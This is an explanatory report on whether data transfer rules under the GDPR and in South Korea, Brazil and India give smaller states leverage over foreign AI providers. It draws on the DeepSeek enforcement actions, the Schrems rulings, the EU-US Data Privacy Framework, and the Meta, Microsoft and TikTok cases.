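# Whether Data Transfer Restrictions Give Smaller States Real Leverage over Foreign AI Models

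## What do data transfer rules control, and what would count as leverage over an AI model?

Data transfer rules are the parts of privacy law that determine when an organisation may send information about people to another country. European legislators wrote the best-known set in 2016, years before the first popular chatbot. The rules now matter for artificial intelligence because a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models, and people elsewhere mostly use those models over the internet. A question typed in Milan or Jakarta therefore usually ends up on a foreign company's computers.

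Governments of countries without a leading AI company have few ways to influence the leading companies abroad. They cannot inspect the laboratories, and they tax little of the profit. Many do have a privacy law and a data protection authority to enforce it. The question is whether these give them leverage, meaning the ability to make a foreign company do something it would not otherwise have done, with consequences the government is willing to accept.

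### Personal data and the organisations that handle them

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, through details such as a name, a location, an online identifier or a combination of physical and social traits. A chat about a skin rash is therefore personal data if the user's account has an email address attached. The definition of "processing" is also broad and includes collecting, storing, consulting, altering, disclosing and deleting data.

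The EU is negotiating how broadly to define personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that data should not always count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

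The law then distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is normally a controller. If a bank buys access to the same model to answer its customers' questions, the bank is the controller and the AI company is usually its processor, at least for the work the bank has ordered. India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* has the same two roles but calls the controller a "Data Fiduciary".

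Both laws apply to companies with no office in the territory. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, so it covers free chatbots offered there. India's Act likewise covers processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. Both laws claim authority over these companies, but collecting a fine from one with no local staff or bank account is a separate problem.

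### Three kinds of rule

An adequacy decision is a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. In the EU, the Commission makes this finding with the member states' approval, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. It must consider the other country's courts, privacy regulator and treaties, and its public authorities' access to personal data. It must also review each decision at least every four years, and suspend, amend or repeal it if protection has fallen too far. While a decision stands, transfers to the country have the same standing as transfers inside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page. In January 2026 the EU and Brazil recognised each other's laws as adequate, Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise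 Data Protection Standards*. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, counts 16 earlier EU decisions and places this one within a broader trade partnership. The Commission mainly judges a country's law and institutions, so any pressure falls first on a foreign government and only indirectly on an AI company.

Transfer safeguards are commitments that permit a transfer to a country without an adequacy decision. The most common are standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has adopted in advance and which sender and recipient can sign without a regulator's permission. A multinational can instead write binding corporate rules for its own group, which a data protection authority must approve. In either case, the people whose data are transferred must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. A contract alone may not secure these, because it does not bind the government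 of the receiving country. The GDPR also has exceptions for specific situations, such as when a person explicitly consents after the sender has warned them of the risks, or when the transfer is necessary to perform a contract with that person.

A localisation mandate is a law requiring organisations to store or process certain data inside the country. Russia's covers personal data in general, Australia's covers health records, and India's central bank has applied one to payment data since 2018. Some mandates forbid the data to leave, while others require only that a copy stay in the country. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish localisation from what they call data sovereignty, which would mean control over both the data's location and the technology that stores and processes it. They argue that a country can fully enforce local storage and still depend on foreign cloud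 services, foreign programming interfaces and models trained by others. Both work for the consultancy Accenture and write in a personal capacity, but their distinction holds regardless, because a server's location does not determine who can operate it.

Countries also differ in whether they allow transfers by default. Chapter V of the GDPR bars every transfer out of the EU unless it meets one of the listed conditions. *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, therefore tells exporters to check first for an adequacy decision. Under section 16 of India's 2023 Act, data may go to any country unless the government restricts transfers there by official notice, though stricter laws for particular sectors, such as the payments rule, still apply. Section 16 does not take effect until May 2027. As of September 2026, the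 government had not published a list of restricted countries, according to Dhumal's *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*.

The two designs create different bargaining positions. A European exporter bears the burden of proof even when no official is paying attention, and a regulator can single out one company that has failed to meet it. Indian officials acting under section 16 would have to name a whole country. Naming the United States would be a serious diplomatic act, so India could threaten to use this power more easily than it could actually use it.

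### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a woman in Nairobi asks a chatbot whether her blood pressure tablets are safe in pregnancy. Her phone sends the question to the servers of the chatbot's provider, a company headquartered in California. Lawyers would call this direct collection, because the provider receives the data straight from her and no Kenyan organisation sends them abroad.

A server then runs the text through the model, a step called inference. The model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model she did.

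The provider usually stores the conversation so that she can come back to it, and may also keep logs to detect faults and abuse. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a guide by an outside expert that does not state the board's position, lists such logs among the places where personal data can remain and leak.

The provider may later use her conversation to train another model. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Four also appeared to train on children's chats. These policies show what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. The sample includes no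 Chinese companies.

Each of these operations can take place in a different country, so providers that sell regional hosting to businesses make two separate promises. Data residency is a commitment to store a customer's data in a chosen country or region. Inference residency is a commitment to run the computation there too. A Kenyan hospital with only data residency could have its records stored in one country and its prompts processed in another.

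Model weights are separate from these data flows. Most commonly, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text to those servers and get text back without ever receiving the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the hospital could answer the same question without the text leaving the building. Transfer rules cover personal data leaving a country, whereas weights, if they cross the border at all, enter it. Personal data and weights are connected through training, where personal data helps set the weights and the model may memorise some of that data.

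### Which states count as smaller

In this report, a smaller state is a country with no company that trains frontier AI models, whatever its population. Italy, South Korea, Kenya and Indonesia all qualify. South Korea comes closest to having such a company, because firms such as Naver and LG train large models, though these do not match the leading American systems. Public spending alone does not give a country a frontier company. India has committed about $1.14 billion to a national AI programme and still depends on foreign companies for the strongest models.

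The four countries differ greatly as markets. Italy, South Korea and Kenya each have between 50 and 60 million people, but Italy and South Korea each have well over ten times Kenya's average income and well over ten times as many households and firms that could pay for a subscription. Indonesia has around 280 million people and an average income between Kenya's and South Korea's. A provider might value Indonesia more for the users it could have there in ten years than for what users pay today.

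Italy is also a special case legally because it applies the GDPR together with the rest of the EU. Only the European Commission can issue adequacy decisions, and Italy cannot block transfers of personal data to other member states on data protection grounds, so companies can keep that data in Ireland or Germany instead of Italy. EU membership gives Italy's regulator more influence than Kenya's, but it also removes some choices that Kenya's government has.

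This report treats the EU as a comparison, not as a smaller state. The EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous people, long experience of enforcement and a single transfer law. If it has failed to get something from AI companies through transfer rules, a country with a fraction of its market is unlikely to get it the same way. Where the EU has succeeded, the result could have come from the rule or from the size of its market.

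### Three levels of effect

A state might affect a foreign AI service at three levels.

1. **Where and how the provider handles data.** The state might get local storage, local computation, shorter retention or an end to training on its residents' chats.
2. **Whether, and on what terms, the provider offers the service.** The provider might add an age check or a proper notice, appoint a local representative, delay a launch or withdraw.
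3. **How the model behaves.** The state might change what the model refuses, how it treats a disputed border or how well it handles a national language. A provider can do some of this without touching the weights, by filtering answers or adding standing instructions for users in one country. Retraining changes the model for everyone, unless the provider maintains a separate version.

A change at one of these levels is leverage only if the law helped cause it. If a provider opens storage in Seoul because Korean companies will pay extra for it, the law may have had nothing to do with the decision. When a regulator blocks an app, as Italy's did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, it shows that it can keep a service out of its market. It has leverage over the provider only if the provider changes something to avoid or end the ban.

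### When a provider complies

A provider facing a demand from one state can give way or leave. It should give way when

P > C + S

where P is the profit it would lose by leaving, C is the cost of complying, and S is the cost of other states then asking for the same. Take some invented figures. A provider earns $30 million a year in a country whose government wants its residents' chats stored locally, at a cost of $12 million a year. On those two numbers the provider stays. If it expects that agreeing would bring similar demands elsewhere, costing another $25 million, the total comes to $37 million and it leaves, although it could easily have afforded this one country's request.

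P has to include more than current subscriptions, because free users, who may cost more than they bring in today, supply chats for training and may pay later. C depends heavily on the level of the demand. Storing data in another region is cheap for a provider that already rents servers there, whereas a separate version of a model needs its own testing and upkeep for as long as it is in service. S can also help a smaller state. Once a provider has built a feature to satisfy the EU, offering it to Kenya costs much less, and the precedent already exists.

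The provider's third option is to ignore the demand and keep operating. If it has no staff or assets in the country, it can do this until the government blocks the service or deters its business customers. The provider therefore weighs P multiplied by the chance that refusing will lose it the market. If the regulator has few staff and has never blocked a service, that chance may be close to zero, however many users the country has.

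Let L be what the state loses if the provider leaves: disruption to the firms and schools that relied on the service, the work of moving to another, and any retaliation by the provider's home state, the country whose law governs its headquarters. Let H be the harm the state sees in letting the service continue unchanged. The threat to exclude the provider is believable only if H is greater than L. Heavy use of one service raises both P and L, so a country can become more valuable to a provider while becoming more dependent on it. Substitutes can lower L without lowering P. A country whose hospitals and ministries could switch within weeks to a rival provider, or to an open-weight model on their own machines, has a small L, and its market may be worth just as much to the provider.

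## Which data flows of an AI service do transfer rules reach?

Personal data can leave a country without anyone making a "transfer" in the legal sense. Chapter V of the GDPR applies only to transfers, a term the regulation does not define. Its meaning matters because a regulator can order an organisation to stop a transfer that does not meet the chapter's conditions.

European regulators have agreed on a working definition in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A flow is a transfer only if it meets three conditions:

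1. A controller or processor, called the exporter, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, called the importer, or gives it access to them.
3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the GDPR already applies to it.

Most disputes about AI services concern the second condition, which requires two separate organisations. A company that moves data between its own computers in two countries makes no transfer. Companies in one corporate group can count as separate organisations, so a subsidiary that sends customer data to its foreign parent is usually making a transfer. The guidelines are advisory, and a court could read the GDPR differently.

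### A user typing into a foreign chatbot

In the EDPB's first example, Maria, who lives in Italy, orders a dress online from a company that targets European customers but has no presence in the EU. She enters her name and address herself. The EDPB concludes that Chapter V, which contains the GDPR's transfer rules, does not apply, because a person disclosing her own data is not a controller or processor and so there is no exporter. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the shop.

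The same applies to a chatbot run entirely from abroad. If the woman who asked about her blood pressure tablets lived in Rome instead of Nairobi, her question would cross the border and might stay on a foreign server for years, but sending it there would not count as a transfer.

Small changes to the facts can change whether transfer rules apply. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, which acts as an exporter when it sends their chats to the United States. A self-employed translator who pastes a client's letter into a foreign chatbot is probably an exporter too, because the translator is handling someone else's data for work. It is less certain whether a shop that embeds a foreign chatbot in its website is an exporter. The EDPB treats the website's operator, not the visitor, as the sender of data collected through cookies, and a regulator could apply the same reasoning to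 an embedded chat window.

### A local company sending customer records to a foreign model

In another of the EDPB's examples, an Austrian company makes a transfer when it gives customer data to a processor outside the EU. By the same reasoning, a bank makes a transfer when it sends customers' questions to a model hosted in the United States.

Many companies never deal with the model's developer and instead buy software from a local supplier whose product calls the foreign model. When a bank does this, the supplier is the exporter, acting on the bank's instructions, but the bank remains responsible and can be liable. The bank therefore needs to know which models its suppliers use.

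The bank could instead hire the provider's European subsidiary. If the subsidiary processes the data only in the EU and nobody outside the EU has access, there is no transfer, even if the parent company is American. The subsidiary would make a transfer if it obeyed a foreign government's order to hand over the data. The EDPB expects the customer to assess that possibility before signing the contract.

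### Staff abroad viewing data stored locally

The EDPB treats remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, even if someone only views the data on a screen to fix a fault, provided the viewer works for a separate controller or processor. Storing data in Frankfurt therefore does not by itself prevent a transfer. In the EDPB's example, a foreign company gives technical support to European businesses and looks at data they keep in the EU, so each business is transferring data to that company.

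The EDPB contrasts this with George, an employee of a Polish company who opens its database while on a business trip abroad. He is part of the company, so the data have not gone to anyone else.

AI providers often need staff to read logs when a model fails or a user abuses it. If engineers at an American provider can open a German hospital's logs, the hospital is transferring data, even if its contract requires storage in Germany. No transfer takes place when the same engineers read chats that their company collected directly from German consumers, although this may be just as intrusive.

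### Scraping public web pages for training

The guidelines contain no example about scraping, the automated copying of web pages that developers use to gather training text. Under the three conditions, scraping usually seems not to be a transfer, because a newspaper that publishes an article has not sent it to a particular foreign developer or given that developer special access. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2003 in *Lindqvist*, a case under the GDPR's predecessor about a Swedish woman who posted details of fellow church volunteers online. The Court reasoned that if publishing a page were a transfer, every page containing personal data would involve a transfer to every country with internet access.

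When a site owner licenses its archive to a foreign developer and delivers it through an account or data feed, there is a specific recipient, so the delivery is a transfer. Developers who pay for text can therefore face more transfer restrictions than developers who scrape it.

A developer might send scraped pages to a contractor outside the EU for sorting or labelling. That would be a transfer if the GDPR applied to the developer's work. The GDPR may not apply if the developer has no European establishment and does not offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Whether the trained weights contain personal data is a separate dispute.

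### Did DeepSeek make a transfer?

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or remove its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply. In June the authority published its finding in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025) and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Neither company blocked it.

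BlnBDI, Berlin's data protection authority, found that DeepSeek had breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for transfers to countries without an EU adequacy decision, such as China. It said that Chinese authorities had extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek had not shown that users' data received protection equivalent to the EU's.

Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, objects in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that this is the wrong article. He points out that DeepSeek had no European company collecting data and sending them on. Users' messages went straight to servers in China, and the Chinese company was the controller from the moment of collection. The EDPB has said that Chapter V does not apply when users send their data directly to a foreign controller in this way. A court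 could therefore overturn an otherwise justified measure because the regulator relied on the wrong rule.

Berlin's case is strongest where DeepSeek passes the data on to other companies. The authority's press release mentioned "Chinese data processors", and its annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, tied the breach more specifically to DeepSeek's failure to show that data passed to processors in China remained protected.

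In the EDPB's second example, the shop where Maria ordered a dress hires a processor outside the EU to help with orders. Giving the processor her details is a transfer, although collecting them from her was not. The EDPB also says that a foreign company covered by the GDPR must follow Chapter V when it sends data to a recipient "in the same or another third country". DeepSeek could therefore make a transfer by giving a German user's chat to a cloud company in the same Chinese city.

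There is some evidence that DeepSeek passed chats on. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that South Korea's privacy regulator found DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, among others. DeepSeek said it did so for cloud, security and user-interface purposes, and it blocked new transfers in April 2025. But the finding concerned the Korean service, and the Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) did not name the processors that handled German users' data. DeepSeek's privacy policy for Europe described the flow as either "a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer".

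Berlin's finding is therefore defensible if it is limited to the processors, but that narrower finding supports a smaller demand than the one the authority made. DeepSeek could do the processors' work itself and keep every chat on its own machines in China, and there would no longer be an importer. An order under Article 46 could force DeepSeek to drop a contractor without bringing any data back to Europe.

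Continuing to use the contractors lawfully would be harder. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses are for recipients whose processing the GDPR does not already cover. The GDPR probably does cover a processor helping DeepSeek serve Europeans, and in 2023 the Commission was still preparing clauses for such processors. Even suitable clauses would not bind the Chinese government.

A broader argument for Berlin is that the transfer rules are meant to preserve protection when data go abroad. A German user is equally exposed to the Chinese authorities whether the data arrive directly or through a European company. The EDPB accepts that the risks can be similar but tells regulators to deal with them under other parts of the GDPR. The Court of Justice could prefer Berlin's view, but the EDPB's guidelines favour Christakis on direct collection.

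### What the GDPR still requires without a transfer

A foreign provider that offers a chatbot to people in the EU needs a legal basis for using their data (Article 6) and must tell them how it uses the data (Articles 12 to 14). It must keep the data secure (Article 32) and, if it has no European establishment, normally appoint a representative there (Article 27). DeepSeek did not appoint one until late May 2025.

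The EDPB also expects the provider to consider the laws of the country where it processes the data, and says the provider may conclude that extensive security measures are necessary "or even that it would not be lawful" to process the data there. A regulator could therefore oppose storage in China without calling it a transfer. Italy's authority relied on Article 32 when it acted against DeepSeek, a choice Christakis and Raj consider more precise than Berlin's.

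The article a regulator relies on affects both the possible fine and the evidence it needs. The GDPR caps fines for breaching the transfer rules in Chapter V at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the security requirements in Article 32, the limits are €10 million or 2%, but a regulator can reach the higher limit by showing that the provider also broke the general principles in Article 5, which include keeping data secure. Under Chapter V, the regulator can point to missing safeguards, whereas under Article 32 it has to show that the provider's security does not match the risk, which may require technical evidence that the provider controls.

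### South Korea, Brazil and India

The main transfer rule in South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is Article 28-8. It covers giving someone abroad personal data or letting them view it, outsourcing processing abroad, and storing data there. A company may do these things only with separate consent or on another listed ground. One ground allows outsourcing or storage abroad that is necessary for the company's contract with the person, if the company discloses the arrangement. A Korean bank may therefore be able to use a foreign model without asking each customer for consent.

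The Act's transfer rules do not seem to cover a foreign chatbot that keeps Korean users' messages, although the word "storing" could be read to include it. The Act's implementing decree deals separately with foreign companies that collect data directly from people in South Korea, and requires them to name the country where they process the data. The Korean finding about DeepSeek's transfers likewise concerned data it had passed to other companies in China and the United States.

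Brazil has the clearest rule. Under the regulation on international transfers that its data protection authority issued in August 2024, an organisation abroad that collects data directly from a person is not making an international transfer, though Brazil's general data protection law can still apply to the collection. As in the EU, a transfer needs an exporter and an importer, and giving another organisation access to the data is enough to count as one.

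India's position is less settled. Section 16 covers transfers "by a Data Fiduciary", but the Act does not define a transfer. A foreign chatbot provider covered by the Act is itself a Data Fiduciary, so officials could argue that it makes a transfer whenever it moves Indian users' data to its home country. The provider could reply that it received the data abroad and has transferred nothing. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government set requirements for making data available to a foreign state or bodies that state controls, which addresses government access more directly than section 16 does.

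| Flow | EU | South Korea | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types into a chatbot run from abroad | Not a transfer | Probably not; provider must name the country | Not a transfer | Unclear |
| Local company sends customer records to a foreign model | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer, allowed unless the government restricts the country |
| Staff abroad view data stored locally | Transfer if they work for a separate organisation | Transfer if they work for a separate organisation; own staff unclear | Transfer if they work for a separate organisation | Unclear |
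| Foreign developer scrapes public pages | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Act excludes data that people made public themselves |

The scraping entries for the EU, South Korea and Brazil are readings of the rules, not decisions in actual cases. India's exclusion does not cover everything online. For example, the Act can still apply if a person's medical history is posted by someone else who has no legal duty to post it.

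### Who has to comply

A patient in Vienna could put the same question to the same American model in three ways. If she uses an app run entirely from California, sending the question is not a transfer. If she asks through her hospital's website, the hospital makes a transfer when it forwards the question to the provider. If she uses an app operated by the provider's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary makes a transfer when it sends her question to California. The regulator can easily find the hospital and the subsidiary, and can fine both.

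The same is true outside AI. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined MLU B.V., the company behind the European version of the Yango taxi app, €100 million over data sent to Russia, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker May 2026* (2026). Because MLU is a Dutch company, the authority did not have to pursue a business with no presence in the EU.

Transfer rules therefore burden local business customers and providers with a local company the most. A provider that runs a consumer app from abroad can avoid much of Chapter V, but it may have to deal with several authorities at once. Christakis and Raj note that several authorities could pursue DeepSeek simultaneously because it had no main establishment in the EU. A company that has one normally deals with a single lead authority in cross-border cases.

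A smaller state with similar rules would also put pressure on its own banks, hospitals and software companies first. The foreign provider comes under pressure when those customers refuse to buy unless it changes where or how it handles their data. A government whose citizens mostly use free apps, and whose companies buy little AI, has few such customers to work through. The government would need to rely on its other privacy rules or on blocking the apps.

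## What have adequacy decisions and transfer safeguards won from foreign governments and companies?

Transfer rules have had their largest effect on American surveillance practice. The EU's Court of Justice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020, and each time the American government made new commitments to obtain a replacement. Regulators have won less from individual companies, and it has taken them longer.

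### How the Commission grants adequacy and how courts take it away

No country can demand an adequacy decision. The European Commission picks candidates partly by the strength of their trade and political ties with the EU. A decision then takes four steps:

1. Commission officials and the foreign government compare their systems, often for several years. Foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a test the Court of Justice set in 2015. The foreign government may change its law or issue extra rules to close the gaps.
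2. The Commission publishes a draft, and the EDPB gives an opinion that does not bind it.
3. A committee of member states votes. Approval normally takes 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population.
4. The Commission adopts the decision. The European Parliament can object but has no veto. In May 2023 it urged the Commission not to approve the current American framework, and the Commission approved it in July.

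The Commission must then keep the decision under review, but both American decisions that ended were struck down in court. Opponents can challenge a decision in two ways. A person directly affected can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, normally within about two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Alternatively, someone can complain to a data protection authority about one company's transfers. If the dispute reaches a national court, that court can ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. The authority may investigate the complaint but must respect the decision until the Court of Justice rules. If the Court strikes it down, companies may have no time to adjust, as in 2020, when the Court refused to allow a grace period.

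### Sending data without an adequacy decision

Where no adequacy decision applies, an exporter usually signs the Commission's standard clauses with the recipient. Since 2020 it has also had to carry out what practitioners call a transfer impact assessment. Under the EDPB's recommendations, the exporter first records what it sends, to whom and under which safeguard. It then examines whether law or official practice in the receiving country would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises, for instance because an intelligence agency could secretly compel it to hand over data. If so, the exporter must add protections, such as encryption with keys that stay in Europe. If no protection is good enough, it may not send the data. It must repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

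The clauses also require the recipient to tell the exporter about government demands where the law permits, and to challenge any demand it has good reason to think unlawful.

Encryption protects stored files well but does little for a hosted chatbot, because a model normally needs readable text to answer. The European Data Protection Board could not identify a technical measure that would protect data when a cloud company must see it in readable form and is subject to excessive government powers. A European bank sending prompts to a model in such a country therefore has to show that the laws granting those powers will not be applied to its data in practice. An adequacy decision spares the bank that work, which is one reason American cloud and AI companies value the one they have.

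### What the United States changed

In 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had just revealed how much data American intelligence agencies could obtain from technology companies. Schrems's case ended Safe Harbor, a 2000 decision covering American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

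The American government's first response was modest. Under Privacy Shield, the replacement the Commission approved in 2016, it gave written assurances about limits on surveillance and appointed a State Department ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. Congress also gave citizens of designated allied countries the right to sue over some federal records. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020 in *Schrems II*, finding that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) gives surveillance and redress as the grounds for both rulings.

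President Biden went further in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which limited electronic surveillance to twelve listed objectives and required agencies to collect only what is necessary and proportionate to them. It also let Europeans complain through their national data protection authority without having to prove that anyone spied on them. An official in the intelligence services investigates, and the complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the agencies. At both stages, the complainant receives a standard reply that does not reveal whether there was any surveillance.

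European pressure clearly led the United States to create the redress mechanism, which had little domestic support. Kenneth Propp of Georgetown University called the safeguards "specifically designed" to meet the European court's standard, as quoted in *European General Court dismisses Latombe challenge, upholds EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After its first review of the resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the Commission concluded that the American authorities had put all of its elements in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

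But the concession came from the president, who can withdraw it without Congress. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, did not change in response to either ruling. When Congress renewed the section in 2024, it widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

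The Court of Justice made the EU's threat to stop data transfers credible. The Commission had approved American protections three times and had strong commercial reasons to keep doing so. Judges deciding whether a transfer breaches a fundamental right do not weigh trade retaliation the same way, so American negotiators could not rely on the EU's fear of disruption to save Privacy Shield. Market size also mattered, since thousands of American companies had used each arrangement and wanted it back.

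### Does the Data Privacy Framework still stand?

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework remains in force, despite reports in summer 2026 that it had collapsed. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court in 2023 to annul the adequacy decision for the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, and lost in September 2025. The judges accepted that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the collection afterwards, and found that the Data Protection Review Court provides this review, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. They assessed the law and facts as of July 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision, so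 they did not rule on anything the second Trump administration had done.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds of appeal. Two concern whether the review court is independent enough, given the rules on appointing and dismissing its judges, and whether it can count as a tribunal established by law when Congress did not create it. The other two concern bulk collection without prior authorisation and the president's power to add secretly to the purposes for which bulk collection is allowed.

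Events in Washington have since weakened the arrangement. In January 2025 the administration dismissed several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which, according to IAPP, oversees how the review court functions. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' privacy promises under the framework.

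*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Schrems's organisation noyb, argues that the Trump v. Slaughter ruling destroys the framework, because EU treaty law requires independent oversight and the Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times. The EDPB's chair wrote to the Commission about the ruling (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*), asking for a review but not a suspension, as PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026) points out. At a conference in November, an American official said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and a Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

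It is less clear whether the ruling also undermines the Data Protection Review Court. Propp and Swire (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, argue that it does not, because the Supreme Court was considering limits that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the review court's judges are protected by an executive order and a Justice Department regulation. Schrems's organisation sees the reliance on an executive order as the weakness, since a president can rewrite one at any time. Both points can be right, because the ruling may leave the review court untouched while the president remains free to abolish it.

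In its briefing *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the law firm Skadden considers the Commission unlikely to repeal its own decision and sees the Court of Justice as the greater risk. In November, Schrems was preparing a new challenge.

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, and a month later Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency about renewing it. European critics had sought limits on this surveillance power for more than a decade, but it lapsed because Congress did not act. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported disagreement about what the lapse would mean in practice.

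### What enforcement did to Meta and Microsoft

After *Schrems II*, Meta kept sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses. In May 2023 the DPC found that neither the clauses nor Meta's additional measures made up for the gaps in American law. It fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it five months to suspend further transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing data it had already moved.

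Meta had warned investors that without a lawful way to transfer data it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It never had to choose between leaving and rebuilding its systems, because in July, before either deadline, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework and Meta began to rely on it. Meta kept European data in the United States and appealed against the fine. The DPC's order probably added to the pressure for a new framework, but Biden had signed his executive order seven months earlier.

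The Microsoft case concerned one of the company's customers, the European Commission. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions under a separate but very similar law, decided in March 2024 that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the transfer rules. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and the Commission had not secured equivalent protection for data leaving Europe. The supervisor gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to stop all data flows from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its contractors in countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court.

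The supervisor closed its enforcement proceedings in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had changed the contract. The new terms specify what Microsoft may use the data for and which recipients and countries may receive it, and they limit Microsoft to the Commission's documented instructions. They also restrict when Microsoft may rely on foreign law to hand over data or to keep a government's demand secret from the Commission. The supervisor noted that other EU institutions buying under the same agreement could benefit.

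This is a better example of leverage over a company than Meta's case, because Microsoft accepted terms it had not previously given this customer. But Microsoft had begun moving European customers' data into regional data centres before the decision, so the supervisor was not responsible for every change. The order also largely spared transfers to the United States, where Microsoft had joined the Data Privacy Framework.

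### TikTok and the Irish courts

In May 2025 the DPC announced fines of €530 million against TikTok. Staff at an affiliate in China could remotely view European users' data stored elsewhere, which counted as a transfer. TikTok had relied on standard clauses, but the DPC found that it had not shown that the data received equivalent protection. TikTok had to make its processing comply within six months or suspend the transfers.

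TikTok sued and obtained a pause on the Data Protection Commission's decision. Mr Justice Mulcahy of the Irish High Court found the evidence of TikTok's losses "robust" and the possible harm to users' rights "far from certain", as quoted in Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*. The Supreme Court kept the pause in place in April 2026, partly because the High Court was due to rule fairly soon, according to Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ.

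On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the DPC's findings against TikTok but cancelled the corrective orders and sent them back for reconsideration. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the judge held that an exporter must be able to demonstrate that data are safe abroad, rejecting TikTok's argument that it need only satisfy itself of this. A serious gap in the company's assessment is enough to prove a breach, so the regulator does not have to study Chinese law itself.

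The DPC lost on the remedy because it had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law from TikTok, and because it had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of European data centres and access controls, did not justify a different order. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the court left the amount of the fines to a separate judgment. At the end of June the DPC had not yet decided whether to impose new measures, according to Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*. The transfers were continuing nearly five years after the inquiry opened.

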